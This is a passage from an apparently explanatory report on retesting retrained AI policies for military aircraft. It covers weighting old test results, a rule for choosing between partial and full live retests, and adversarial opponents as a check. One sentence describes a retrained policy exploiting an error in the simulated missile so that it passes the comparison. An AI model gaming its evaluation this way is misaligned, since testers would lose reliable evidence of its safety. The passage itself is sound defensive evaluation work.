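new ones, where v = p(1 − p) is the variance of a single test. With a success rate of 90 per cent and a typical difference of 6 percentage points, the 100 old tests are worth 20 new ones, which is a weight of a fifth. Even a million old tests would be worth only 25. For a policy retrained from scratch, s is the spread between training seeds. If that is 10 points, the 100 old tests are worth about eight.

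Measured differences between environments could help where there is no such record. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), a report for DOT&E, describes work on Bayesian methods for combining contractor, developmental, simulated and operational tests. Wach, Krometis and colleagues (2022), in *Pairing Bayesian Methods and Systems Theory to Enable Test and Evaluation*, propose carrying confidence from one test to the next according to how alike the systems and missions are. They ran the same image-recognition program on a cheap drone and a better one, and used both to watch cars on the same street. The missions were almost identical, but one camera had 5 megapixels and the other 21. Success with the cheap drone raised their confidence in the better one, but they published no figures for the increase.

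There is no established formula for turning similarity into a weight. A long transfer distance is a reason to lower the weight, but a short one is a poor reason to raise it, because the distance measure can miss a change such as a reversed control. Running the frozen policy in simulators of both environments is a better guide, because it measures the change in success rate directly.

### Choosing between a partial and a full retest

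The Acquisition Innovation Research Center expects that, as development speeds up, programmes may return to tests of the whole system without first repeating extensive tests of the model. This makes sense if the model is unchanged, but after retraining it would mean skipping the cheapest tests and the ones most likely to reveal forgetting. Testers should repeat all simulated tests after any change to the policy, so the choice between a partial and a full retest mainly concerns live trials.

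One workable rule is to run the old and new versions through the same few thousand simulated engagements and find the share that only the old version survived. Subtracting this share from the old survival rate gives a lower bound on the new rate. If that bound still meets the claim in every condition, a partial retest is enough, with a few live flights paired with simulated ones. Otherwise the policy needs the full set of live trials.

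For example, suppose the claim is a survival rate of 85 per cent, and earlier tests support a rate of at least 90 per cent for policy 4.2. If policy 4.3 newly loses 3 per cent of the engagements, its rate should be at least 87 per cent, and a partial retest is enough. If it newly loses 8 per cent, it needs a full retest, even if it also newly survives another 8 per cent. Its average survival rate would be the same, but its behaviour would have changed too much for the old flights to describe it well. The tester can make the same comparison for an unchanged policy by running it in simulators of the old and new aircraft, or against the old and new missiles.

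The rule depends on the simulator being accurate. If the new policy has learned to exploit an error in the simulated missile, it will lose few of the engagements the old policy won, and so look safe. Chance can make the new policy look worse than it is, because the same policy may win an engagement once and lose it the next time. Running the old policy twice on the same engagements shows how many outcomes change by chance.

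Small losses can also add up. Ten updates that each lower a policy's score by 2 percentage points would look harmless one at a time, but together they would lower it by 20. The tester should therefore compare each new version with the last one that passed a full retest. This also removes the incentive to split a large change into several small ones.

The few live flights in a partial retest are a weak safeguard. If the tester requires 17 successes in 20 flights, a policy whose true success rate has fallen from 90 to 80 per cent will still pass about 41 per cent of the time, while one still at 90 per cent will fail about 13 per cent of the time. The rule also covers only the engagements on the list. Every retrained policy should therefore face a newly trained opponent as well, as the repaired versions of KataGo did, however few of the listed engagements it loses.
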